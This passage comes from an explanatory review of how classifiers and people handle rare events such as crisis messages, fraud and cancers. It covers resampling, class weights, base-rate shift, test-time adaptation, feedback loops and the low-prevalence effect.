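For three of the four models, adding SMOTE made the result worse than tuning the threshold alone. SMOTE's overall advantage came entirely from the fourth, a neural network. Musayev couldn't test class weights on that network, so giving the rare class more weight may have been enough without synthetic examples. Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the other 15 came from three real datasets.

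Threshold tuning has limits too. On a well-known set of credit-card payments, where 492 of 284,807 were fraudulent, it did not improve a random forest. Across the 45 tasks, its benefit peaked when common cases outnumbered rare ones by 15 to 40 times, and was much smaller beyond 100 times. Musayev suggests that the validation data for the most imbalanced tasks contained too few rare cases to find a good threshold. A clinic with too few rare cases can instead calculate its threshold from a cost ratio, provided its model's probabilities are accurate.

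#### Why SMOTE looked so successful

Intharah and colleagues offer an explanation for SMOTE's long record of good results. Researchers often judge it by the *G-mean*, the square root of the product of sensitivity and the share of ordinary cases that the software correctly lets pass. In the message screen, the G-mean is highest at a threshold of 1, which is where balancing the classes puts it. A method can therefore improve the G-mean just by moving the threshold.

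One study compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and model. SMOTE gave a better G-mean in 83.5% of the comparisons but a better AUROC in only 49.7%. It improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, in 34.3%, and it worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

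The review also reports evidence that rebalancing can help. In a 2019 benchmark on 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of all four models tested, including an increase from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. That benchmark didn't include the strongest models or tuned thresholds. Rebalancing seems to help weaker models more, and it may be more useful when there are several classes. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to data in tables, which leaves the question open for software that reads text or images.

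Some published gains are errors. If researchers oversample before they set aside test data, copies or blends of the test cases end up in the training data. The review estimates that 37% of applied studies using existing resampling methods make this mistake. More than 20 studies on predicting premature birth had reported near-perfect results, which became far worse when other researchers set aside the test data before oversampling.

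Undersampling still makes sense when a dataset is too large to train on or when labels are expensive. Weiss advises keeping every rare case, sampling the common ones, and then correcting for the false base rate this creates. Developers who can use all the data have little reason to discard any.

### Class weights in large neural networks

A developer might prefer to address the problem during training, for example by making a missed emergency count 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. With large neural networks, this may have no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but this effect had largely disappeared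 after 1,000 passes through the data.

Class weights matter when a model can't avoid every error, because they determine which errors count most. A large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no training errors to trade off. As training continues, the boundary between the classes comes to depend on the examples closest to it and hardly at all on their weights. Mathematicians had proved this for simpler networks, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep ones.

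The effect of weighting doesn't always fade. Byrd and Lipton found that some of it survived when they penalised large values inside the network, a common way of preventing overfitting. Removing training examples of one class, instead of reducing their weight, also had a lasting effect. Developers often stop training long before the weights lose their influence. In a test with BERT, an older language model, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually train it on a new task for three or four.

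Giving rare classes more weight in the loss changes the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without weighting, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same end point with or without weighting. A similar early benefit may be why SMOTE helped Musayev's neural network, which stopped training early.

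The same mechanism may explain why class weights hardly affected Liu's decision trees, which can also fit their training data very closely. The clinical results show a similar pattern. Oversampling barely changed the Brier score of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 50 features (0.016 to 0.017), but it more than tripled the score of a model that predicted deaths from sepsis (0.067 to 0.225). The sepsis model knew only each patient's age, sex and number of episodes, so it couldn't have fitted every outcome.

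*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which class weights affected larger models less than smaller ones, and other work that overcame the problem by changing the training penalty. A developer who relies on ordinary class weights could lose the intended protection by training for longer or switching to a bigger network. A threshold applied after training avoids this, but the developer has to set it using messages the network hasn't seen, because a network that fits its training messages perfectly gives them probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even when they would leave a crisis worker unsure.

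## When base rates change and systems adjust to them

A threshold that a developer sets on unseen messages suits the base rate when those messages arrived. The argument that a screen may rightly ignore rare emergencies depends on the clinic knowing this rate and on the rate staying the same. But a heatwave, a drug shortage or a new group of patients can change it within days, and many systems now adjust without human help. Automatic adjustment is useful when emergencies become more common, but it does harm when the system wrongly estimates that they have become rarer, because it then raises the threshold while people are still in danger.

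### Two kinds of change

*Label shift* is a change in base rates while the cases in each class keep looking the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia has spread but looks the same on an X-ray, this is label shift. The true rate may then be even higher than 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to classify unclear cases as healthy. A new X-ray machine that made healthy lungs look cloudy could also produce the 5%. That would be *class-conditional shift*, a change in what the members of a class look like.

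After label shift, each piece of evidence has the same likelihood ratio as before, so the clinic only has to move its threshold. Moving the threshold isn't enough after class-conditional shift, because the old likelihood ratios are wrong.

### A hundredfold surge

Suppose the clinic treats a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and has set the message screen's threshold to 3.3, the best value for a base rate of one emergency in 100,000 messages. A disaster in the region then raises the rate to one in 1,000. In a million messages, the screen now misses about 904 of the 1,000 emergencies and raises about 480 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 1, the best value for the new rate, would cut the misses to about 159 but increase the false alarms to about 158,500. By the clinic's weighting, the old threshold does almost three times as much harm as the new one.

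Staff who read the flagged messages could notice the surge fairly soon, because about 17% of flags would be real instead of 0.2%. A manager who watched only the number of flags might miss the surge, because that number would rise by just a fifth.

### Estimating the new base rate

A clinic that knows the new base rate can correct its software's probabilities with the formula that undoes the effects of resampling. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a way to do this when nobody knows the new rate and the new cases have no labels:

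1. Take the base rate in the training data as the first estimate.
2. Correct the probability of every new message to that estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new messages, and use the average as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round raises the combined probability of the new messages under the estimated rate. The method assumes that the cases within each class look the same as before and that the original probabilities were reasonably accurate.

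Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, and correcting the probabilities raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. For most of the shares they tested, the estimate was too close to the 50% in the training data. If software trained on data in which emergencies were very rare also erred toward its training share, it would underestimate a surge.

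The method can also be slow when the class is very rare. Five rounds were always enough in their test, but in the surge at the clinic they would raise the estimate only from one in 100,000 to about one in 78,000, even with unlimited messages. With such a low starting estimate, the software gives most real emergencies tiny probabilities, so they hardly affect the average. Getting close to the true rate of one in 1,000 would take well over a hundred rounds.

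#### The confusion-matrix method

Another approach uses the number of flags. It takes its name from the *confusion matrix*, a table that compares a model's decisions with the correct labels. Saerens and colleagues describe it as the standard procedure of the time, and Lipton and colleagues developed a version for modern machine learning and proved limits on its error. With two classes, it has three steps:

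1. Measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate on old messages with known labels.
2. Run the software on new messages and record the share that it flags.
3. Find the base rate that would produce this share.

The flagged share is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, so the last step is

base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With its threshold at 2, the message screen has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2.275%. If it flags 2.75% of new messages, the estimated base rate is 0.475/47.725, or about 1%. The probabilities needn't be accurate, because the method uses only the flags. But the screen must flag emergencies at a different rate from ordinary messages, and neither rate can have changed. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a "soft" version that uses the predicted probabilities instead of the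 flags.

The estimate is very noisy when a class is rare. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, the screen should flag about 232 of 10,000 messages, give or take 15, compared with about 228 if there are no emergencies. In more than a third of batches with that one-in-1,000 rate, chance alone would push the count below 228 and make the estimated base rate negative. Lipton and colleagues' limit on the squared error also grows as the rarest class gets rarer. Even for a perfect classifier, it quadruples each time that class's share halves.

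Small changes in ordinary messages can distort the estimate as much as chance can. If the false-alarm rate rose to 2.4%, the estimate would be 0.36%, more than three times the true rate. If it fell to 2.2%, the estimate would be negative.

### When adjustment removes protection

An automatic system is particularly dangerous when it mistakes class-conditional shift for label shift. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an emergency and the screen's threshold is 1. Patients in danger start using expressions that the software doesn't recognise, so their average score falls from 2 to 1. Sensitivity drops from 84% to 50%, so the screen flags fewer messages. The system's confusion-matrix estimate of how common emergencies are therefore halves. In response, the system raises its threshold to about 1.35, and sensitivity falls to 36%. It should have lowered the threshold to 0.5, which would have caught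 69% of emergencies but flagged 31% of ordinary messages.

Reading a sample of flagged messages can help distinguish the two kinds of change. Suppose the share of messages the screen flags rose from 2.3% to 2.75%. If the cause was that emergencies had become ten times more common, about 18 in every 100 flagged messages would be real emergencies. If ordinary messages had instead become more likely to trigger a flag, only about two in 100 would be.

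#### Recent data and old risks

Even a system that receives the true label of every message takes time to adjust to a new base rate. Suppose the clinic estimates its base rate from the last million messages and resets the threshold continuously. During the first million messages of the surge, the estimate climbs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The screen misses about 310 of the 1,000 emergencies in that period, roughly twice as many as it would if the clinic had known the new rate from the start. At 100,000 messages a month, the estimate takes ten months to reach the new rate.

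A system that estimates the base rate from fewer recent messages adjusts faster but forgets rare events. If one in 100,000 messages is an emergency, there is a 37% chance that the last 100,000 contain none. The estimated base rate would then be zero, and zero prior odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so even a plain description of a suicide plan would not raise an alarm. Saerens and colleagues' procedure can't recover from this, because an estimate that starts at zero stays there.

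In *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift*, Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek (2026) tried to choose automatically how many recent labels to use when estimating base rates. Their system classifies each new case from the 20 most similar cases among the last 1,024. It estimates the base rates from between 64 and 1,024 recent labels, extending the window until a statistical test finds that older labels no longer match newer ones.

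The system also has an adjustable setting for how much weight it gives the estimated base rates. Suppose the memory contains one emergency and 1,023 ordinary messages, and the emergency is among the 20 most similar to a new message. The system puts the chance that the new message is an emergency at 5% if it gives the observed base rates full weight, and at 98% if it assumes equal base rates. Callies and colleagues used equal rates in their main tests, on artificial streams of 200,000 cases. When the common and rare classes swapped places, the system balanced errors between the classes about as well as the best competitors, but it was less accurate. Giving the observed rates partial weight improved accuracy and reduced that balance only slightly.

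This setting can't help if the memory contains no emergencies, because none of the 20 similar cases can be an emergency. With 1,024 cases and a base rate of one in 1,000, that happens about 36% of the time. In the tests, the true label arrived after every prediction. But at the clinic, a missed emergency would probably enter the memory as an ordinary message and lower the estimated rate further.

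#### Confidence regions for rare classes

A clinic could instead calculate the range of base rates that fit its data and plan for the high end. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) developed a method for calculating such ranges. They put a margin of error around each entry in the confusion matrix and around the share of new cases that the model assigns to each class. They then keep every combination of base-rate changes possible within those margins and find the highest and lowest value for each class.

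The range of plausible base rates is wide for a rare class. If the message screen flags 232 of 10,000 messages, the ordinary 95% margin of error puts the upper limit for the base rate at about 0.7%, even when sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are known exactly. A clinic that planned for 0.7% with a cost ratio of 1,000 would set its threshold near 0 and flag about half of all ordinary messages.

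Li and colleagues used their ranges to make lists of possible categories that should include the right one in 90% of cases. When the mix of classes changed drastically, lists based on a single best estimate fell below this target, while those based on the full range stayed above it. The ranges can still fail to protect a rare class. Sometimes no possible combination of base rates fits the data, and the method then sets the affected class's rate to zero, which treats the class as certainly absent even though there is no reliable estimate of its rate.

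The method also assumes label shift, in which base rates change but the cases within each class do not. In a simulation where both changed, even lists built with the true base rates included the right category only 87% of the time. The full-range lists included it 91% of the time with 50 cases but only 87.5% with 100,000. With 50 cases, their margins happened to be wide enough to cover the error from changes within the classes as well, but more data narrowed those margins.

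### Systems that learn from their own predictions

Some systems update the model itself during use, which researchers call *test-time adaptation*. New cases usually have no labels, so the model learns from its own predictions. If the model tends to overlook a rare class, each update can strengthen that tendency.

*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) analysed how this happens in software that marks objects in images. A common method adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. Suppose most pixels in a photograph look like healthy skin and a few look like a lesion, and that each adjustment moves every pixel's score by the same amount. Lowering the scores makes the model more confident about the healthy pixels, and raising them makes it more confident about the lesion. Because there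 are more healthy pixels, the scores fall.

Wang and colleagues proved that in this simple model, if healthy pixels hold any majority, however small, and the initial confidence is below about 68%, the probability of every lesion pixel eventually falls to zero. Errors also become hard to undo, because very confident predictions produce almost no further adjustment.

Real models don't move every score equally, but they can fail in similar ways. On photographs of skin lesions, one method of this type scored 0.006 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. A related method helped on images with more balanced classes. Wang and colleagues' remedy gives each class the same total weight, spread over the pixels the model currently assigns to it, however few. It had the best average result in their tests on four kinds of images. But if the model stops assigning any pixels to the lesion, the lesion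 class has no influence on the next update.

Collapse also depends on how fast a model adapts. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested an image classifier on streams in which 50 common classes made up about 84% of the images and 950 rare classes made up the rest. With fast adaptation, the model collapsed in two of three runs, and its average error was 86.8%. They then stored recent predictions and, before the model learned from them, rescaled them so that each class received a chosen share of the total. With this correction, none of the runs collapsed, and the average error fell to 48.1%. With slow adaptation, the same correction increased the error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

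They gave all classes equal shares by default. At the clinic, equal shares would inflate the probabilities just as balanced training data does, so a small minimum share might be more sensible. A minimum share would keep the class in use, but it wouldn't ensure that the software chose the right messages.

A system can also adjust predictions without changing the model. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of cases to refine each prediction. For example, someone who was sitting a moment ago is more likely to be walking than running. The system learns these patterns from the model's original predictions, not the refined ones, so it doesn't treat its own corrections as new evidence. It returns to the original predictions when the order of cases doesn't help. However, it learns less from cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, which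 would include many emergencies that resemble ordinary messages.

### Preparing for a surge

A clinic that can't detect a surge in time can lower its threshold in advance. How far to lower it depends on the expected cost per message, which for a given threshold is

base rate × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × C_FA

The base rate enters this formula only as a multiplier. If the clinic is unsure of the base rate, it can therefore use the expected rate and get the same answer as averaging the cost over all the possible rates. This holds when costs add up linearly.

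Suppose the rate is probably one in 100,000, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a surge to one in 1,000. The expected base rate is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

or about one in 9,200. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best threshold falls from 3.3 to 2.1, and sensitivity rises from about 10% to about 46%. The table gives the results per million messages.

| Planned for | Threshold | Found without a surge (of 10) | Found in a surge (of 1,000) | False alarms |
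|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surge | 3.3 | 1 | 96 | 480 |
| One-in-ten chance | 2.1 | 5 | 457 | 17,500 |
| Certain surge | 1.0 | 8 | 841 | 158,500 |

The middle threshold reduces expected harm by about 23% compared with planning for no surge. If the surge doesn't come, crisis workers spend about 875 hours on false alarms instead of 24, and find only three or four more people in danger. These extra hours are insurance against a surge, but in nine cases out of ten they will seem wasted.

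Even a smaller, one-in-100 chance of the same surge raises the best sensitivity to about 17%, nearly twice what it would be without that risk. A clinic that planned for the most likely rate would ignore both this risk and the larger one, since the most likely rate is one in 100,000 in either case. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify more protection. If the rate were equally likely to be one in 200,000 or three in 200,000, the average would still be one in 100,000 and the best threshold would stay at 3.3.

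This calculation assumes that the clinic can't change its threshold once the surge begins. If staff can recognise a surge within a day, it may be better to keep the higher threshold and lower it when necessary. The calculation also requires a probability for an event that the clinic may never have seen. Saerens and colleagues mention the *min-max* criterion, which avoids the need for that probability by setting the threshold for the least favourable base rate. For the message screen with a cost ratio of 1,000, that rate is about one in 15, and the resulting threshold flags 87% of ordinary messages. Fixing a limit on the miss rate also removes the need to estimate the base rate, since label shift alone doesn't change the share of emergencies that score above a given threshold.

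### When the inputs change too

Knowing the new base rate helps little if the software has lost the information it needs. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, combined 6,968 incidents from four databases of US mass shootings. They trained models to identify which of these past incidents had the most victims, using details such as the location and the attacker's age. The models didn't predict future attacks.

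The Gun Violence Archive was by far the largest of the four databases. Under one definition, only two of its 6,162 incidents (0.03%) belonged to the most severe class, compared with 1.8% to 5.1% in the other databases. It also lacked five of the details that the models used. At their best settings, models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth found 68% to 89% of the most severe incidents when the fourth was one of the smaller databases. When it was the Archive, they found 20% on average, results varied widely between runs, and almost every incident they flagged was a false positive.

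Sharma and Sharma then gave one type of model the true base rates and corrected its probabilities. The model found none of the Archive's most severe incidents, both before and after the correction. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lower base rate normally makes a model flag fewer cases. In the other three databases, the correction reduced sensitivity from 34% to 25%, from 56% to 17% and from 16% to 4%. The model always chose the most probable class, so more accurate base rates led it to miss more of the rare class. A lower threshold could have offset this, but only if the scores still distinguished severe incidents from others.

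Other tests suggest they hardly did. At best, average precision across all thresholds was 0.7% in the Archive, compared with 16% to 43% in the other databases. When Sharma and Sharma hid the same five details in every database, sensitivity in the other three fell to zero from between 54% and 80%. The Archive has so few severe incidents that its exact figures mean little, but the loss of information clearly mattered.

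#### Mammography software after a scanner change

In breast screening, a change of equipment can shift an AI system's scores without any change in the women attending. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* notes that different software versions process mammograms differently, which affects the images an AI tool receives. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* points out that manufacturers also regularly update commercial AI models.

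Adjusting an AI system's threshold can greatly reduce false alarms. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) examined a commercial AI system on scans from a UK screening service that had recalled 5.0% of women for further tests. After a software upgrade on the scanners, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled. Adjusting its threshold reduced the recall rate from about 48% to 13%. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the service had found at screening, and 47 of the 138 whose cancers appeared between appointments. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that separate thresholds for three types of scanner reduced the number of scans an AI system flagged by nearly a third, without reducing cancer detection. The AI still performed less well than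 the existing programme, in which two radiologists read each scan.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system. In older scans from the UK's National Health Service, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The researchers also set the system's thresholds using scans up to eight years old, then ran it at two screening services without letting it affect any woman's care. The system recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologist to read each scan recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

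After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's. One service met this target, with a recall rate of 6.7% for the system and 4.7% for the radiologist, but at the other the rates were still 10% and 4.7%. The system separated cancers from healthy scans as well as it had in the older data, so raising the thresholds was a reasonable response. Kelly and colleagues suggest that larger changes in how scanners produce images may require retraining.

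They relied on the recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. More cancer couldn't have caused the excess recalls. Screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women, so even doubling that rate would have raised the recall rate by less than one percentage point. For the same reason, a normal recall rate is poor evidence that a new threshold still catches most cancers. If a scanner change lowered the scores instead, the system would recall fewer women, and staff might welcome the lighter workload before anyone discovered the missed cancers.

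## How experience teaches people and AI systems to overlook rare cases

A wrong threshold does limited harm if staff soon discover the misses and correct the threshold. The argument that a screen may rightly ignore rare emergencies depends on this. But staff who read only flagged messages learn about almost none of the misses. Prompt, accurate feedback on every case doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make people more reluctant to raise an alarm.

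### One-sided feedback

Feedback is *one-sided* when a system learns the truth only about the cases it flags. The clinic's records therefore list most missed emergencies as ordinary messages.

Suppose the clinic updates its estimate of the base rate after every ten million messages, dividing the emergencies it has confirmed by the messages it has received. The true rate stays at one in 10,000, so each round contains 1,000 emergencies. The clinic treats a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The figures below are invented and are based on the message screen's two bell curves.

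| Round | Base rate the clinic uses | Threshold | Emergencies found (of 1,000) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 | 440 | 157,300 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 1 in 22,700 | 2.56 | 287 | 52,100 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 1 in 34,800 | 2.78 | 219 | 27,600 | 0.79% |

The clinic starts with the correct base rate. It finds 440 emergencies in the first round, so it concludes that only one message in 22,700 is an emergency and raises its threshold. It then finds fewer emergencies, which makes them seem even rarer. By the tenth round, the screen would catch about 11% of emergencies, although the patients had not changed.

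A manager would probably be pleased with these records. Between the first and third rounds, precision almost triples and the number of messages to read falls by more than 80%.

The decline is much smaller if the screen misses few cases to begin with. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same screen starts with a sensitivity of 84% and settles at about 82%. Partial feedback also limits the decline. If a quarter of the misses in the table were eventually discovered, sensitivity would stop falling at about 30%. A clinic that knew it was catching 44% of emergencies could also divide 440 by 0.44 to get the true number of emergencies. But to measure the screen's sensitivity, the clinic needs labelled messages that staff didn't select using the software's flags.

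Retraining can make the loop worse. Only the threshold changes in the table, but software retrained on these records would also treat the missed emergencies as examples of ordinary messages. If it had missed patients who calmly asked about an overdose, it would learn to score such messages even lower.

### Selective labels and apple tasting

Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The hidden errors can be misses or false alarms. A clinic that sees its false alarms but not its misses will tend to flag fewer people. A court, however, never learns which of its detentions were false alarms, because a defendant in jail can't commit the offence that a judge feared, so it has little reason to detain fewer people.

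Learning theorists call a version of the clinic's problem *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992. A worker at a packaging plant has to learn to recognize rotten apples by sight, but can check an apple only by tasting it. Banks have a similar problem with fraud. They want genuine payments to go through without delay, but they learn immediately whether a payment is genuine only if they investigate it.

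*Apple Tasting* (2023) formally defines learning when feedback depends on the prediction. In each round, an adversary picks a case and its true label, and shows the learner only the case. The learner predicts 0 or 1, and sees the label only after predicting 1. Its *regret* is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule in a given set. Learning succeeds if the expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average number of extra mistakes per round shrinks towards zero.

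A learner that flags only what already looks dangerous can fail this test. If it starts out believing that some type of message is harmless, it never flags one and so never finds out that it was wrong. The standard remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that checks a case it would otherwise leave alone with probability

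√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted so far. After 10,000 tastings and 3 mistakes, the learner checks 2% of the cases it would otherwise skip. After 10,000 tastings and 99 mistakes, it checks 10%. The 2020 study kept a separate count for each action its system could take, because some actions were much more common than others. A clinic could likewise count appointment requests and questions about medicines separately, so that a good record on the first wouldn't reduce checks on the second.

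Random choices aren't strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that a learner that sees labels only for the cases it flags can master, without randomness, anything that can be mastered with full feedback in the easiest standard setting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the problem by letting the learner choose the order in which it examines the cases.

A guarantee that an algorithm's average error will shrink towards zero is weaker for rare classes than it sounds. If one message in 10,000 is an emergency, a screen that never flags anything makes only one mistake per 10,000 messages. An algorithm with this guarantee may therefore take a very long time to do better than no screen at all.

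Random checks also take a lot of staff time. After the third round in the table, 781 emergencies remain among almost ten million unflagged messages. Reading 10,000 of these at random would take 500 hours and find 0.8 emergencies on average, with a 46% chance of finding none. The clinic would learn more by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. About 200,000 messages score between 2 and 2.78, and 281 of them are missed emergencies, so reading 10,000 of them would find about 14. Since staff would have read one in 20 of the messages in this range, each emergency they found would represent about 20 emergencies in the range.

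The other 500 missed emergencies score below 2. They include any type the software doesn't recognise at all, so the clinic still needs to check some cases at every score, even if it plants test cases of known types.

### Why small samples hide rare events

A learner can have complete feedback and still overlook rare events if it relies on few cases. If something happens 1% of the time, 82% of samples of 20 cases contain no example, and the rest contain at least one, which is a rate of 5% or more. The average rate across many samples is correct, but a person who relies on a single sample will usually act as if the event never happens.

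Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn about a choice by making it repeatedly act as if rare events deserve less weight than they do. When people instead read the odds, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*. It could affect a crisis worker who has read that one flag in 46 is real. About half of all runs of 30 such flags contain no emergency, so the worker may soon conclude from experience that the flags are worthless.

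In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave tasks of this kind to 110 people and to agents built on two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times, and after every choice saw what both had paid.

In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the gamble won 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise. The gamble lost 0.1 points per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the agents 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on how it received its past results. A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble lost 1 point nine times in ten and won 10 otherwise. The gamble was the better choice in this task, but people chose it only 28% of the time and the agents 14% to 49%.

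People and agents reached these similar averages in different ways. Right after losing 10, the agents mostly avoided the gamble, but one round later they had almost entirely returned to it. Across four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the rule of picking whichever option had just paid more, compared with 67% of people's choices. The agents did this even when every prompt included the full history, so they could have calculated each option's average.

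People were least sensitive to a rare loss three rounds after it, and then became more sensitive again as more rounds passed. A surprise also made them more likely to switch, sometimes to the option that had just lost. After choosing the safe option and seeing the gamble lose 10, they switched to the gamble 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people were looking for patterns in the outcomes.

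An agent that considers only the last outcome will take this gamble 90% of the time. If the loss happened once in 1,000 rounds, the agent would take the gamble 99.9% of the time. A larger loss wouldn't deter the agent, because in almost every round it would act as though the loss couldn't happen.

The experiment is a mild test because a one-in-ten loss isn't very rare, and someone who always gambled would lose only about 10 points over the 100 rounds. Relying on recent outcomes can also be reasonable, since conditions may have changed. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of agents that write themselves lessons after each run, notes that an agent can reasonably take a tool's recent failure as a sign of a current fault unless it has been told that failures are independent. Horowitz and Plonsky didn't tell participants how the payoffs worked, but changing conditions can't easily explain why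 the agents forgot a large loss after a single round.

Language models have done better on other tasks, and the two models here are far weaker than current ones. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks that give immediate rewards and occasional penalties. The models chose the deck with the highest learned value more consistently than people did, but this consistency helps only if that value reflects the rare penalty.

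More experience can stop a system from overlooking rare cases when records are complete. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that learns from past situations which kinds of reasoning a new one needs. In the rare pattern, signals looked normal for a long time and then suddenly worsened. The system's F1 score on this pattern rose from 0.78 with 100 past situations to 0.91 with 250 and 0.996 with 500. One-sided feedback would prevent this improvement, because many rare cases would be missing from the records or labelled as normal.

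### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that established the effect. People in that study missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when targets appeared in 1% of images. Later studies found the effect in searches of baggage scans and medical images, including searches by medical professionals in clinics.

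The leading explanation is that two thresholds change when targets are rare. People give up searching sooner, so they may never look at the target, and they need stronger evidence before they say a target is present.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials and one where they appeared in about half. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. It had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. In the message screen example, this corresponds to moving the threshold while leaving the two bell curves in place.

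The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria because they lacked the data. In most of the rare conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Few conditions used rates below 1%, which are common in real screening.

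Some of this reluctance follows from the cost rule. Suppose that at a 50% base rate Wolfe's searchers raised false alarms as often as they missed targets, 7% of the time. For two bell curves with that much overlap, the threshold with the fewest total errors at a 1% base rate would miss about 53% of targets, well above the searchers' 30%. But a baggage screener shouldn't treat a missed bomb as no worse than an unnecessary bag search. The low-prevalence effect is a problem because it shifts the threshold without anyone having decided how much a miss matters.

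#### Feedback as a cause

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward reporting no target was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn that targets are scarce and become more reluctant to report one.

Without feedback, the effect can disappear. In one study of road hazards, drivers showed the effect for rare hazards only when they received feedback. In a study of searches for abnormal blood cells, experts and novices shifted their threshold only with feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift can reverse. In one experiment, people began to call more neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer. Researchers call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, but they haven't reliably found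 it in visual search.

Accurate feedback shows people their misses, but it also teaches them how rare targets are, and the second effect can outweigh the first. The problem is worse for a crisis worker reviewing flags, only about 2% of which are real. The worker soon learns whether a flag they followed up was a real emergency or a false alarm, but if they dismiss a real emergency after a quick glance, they may never find out. They therefore see nearly all of their false alarms but few of their misses, so the feedback mostly discourages them from raising alarms.

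#### Mind wandering as a cause

Boredom may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 online trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about something else.

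People who were looking for rare targets missed more of them, and they were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency often didn't help them predict who would make a mistake. The participants received no feedback, so feedback can't have caused the extra misses.

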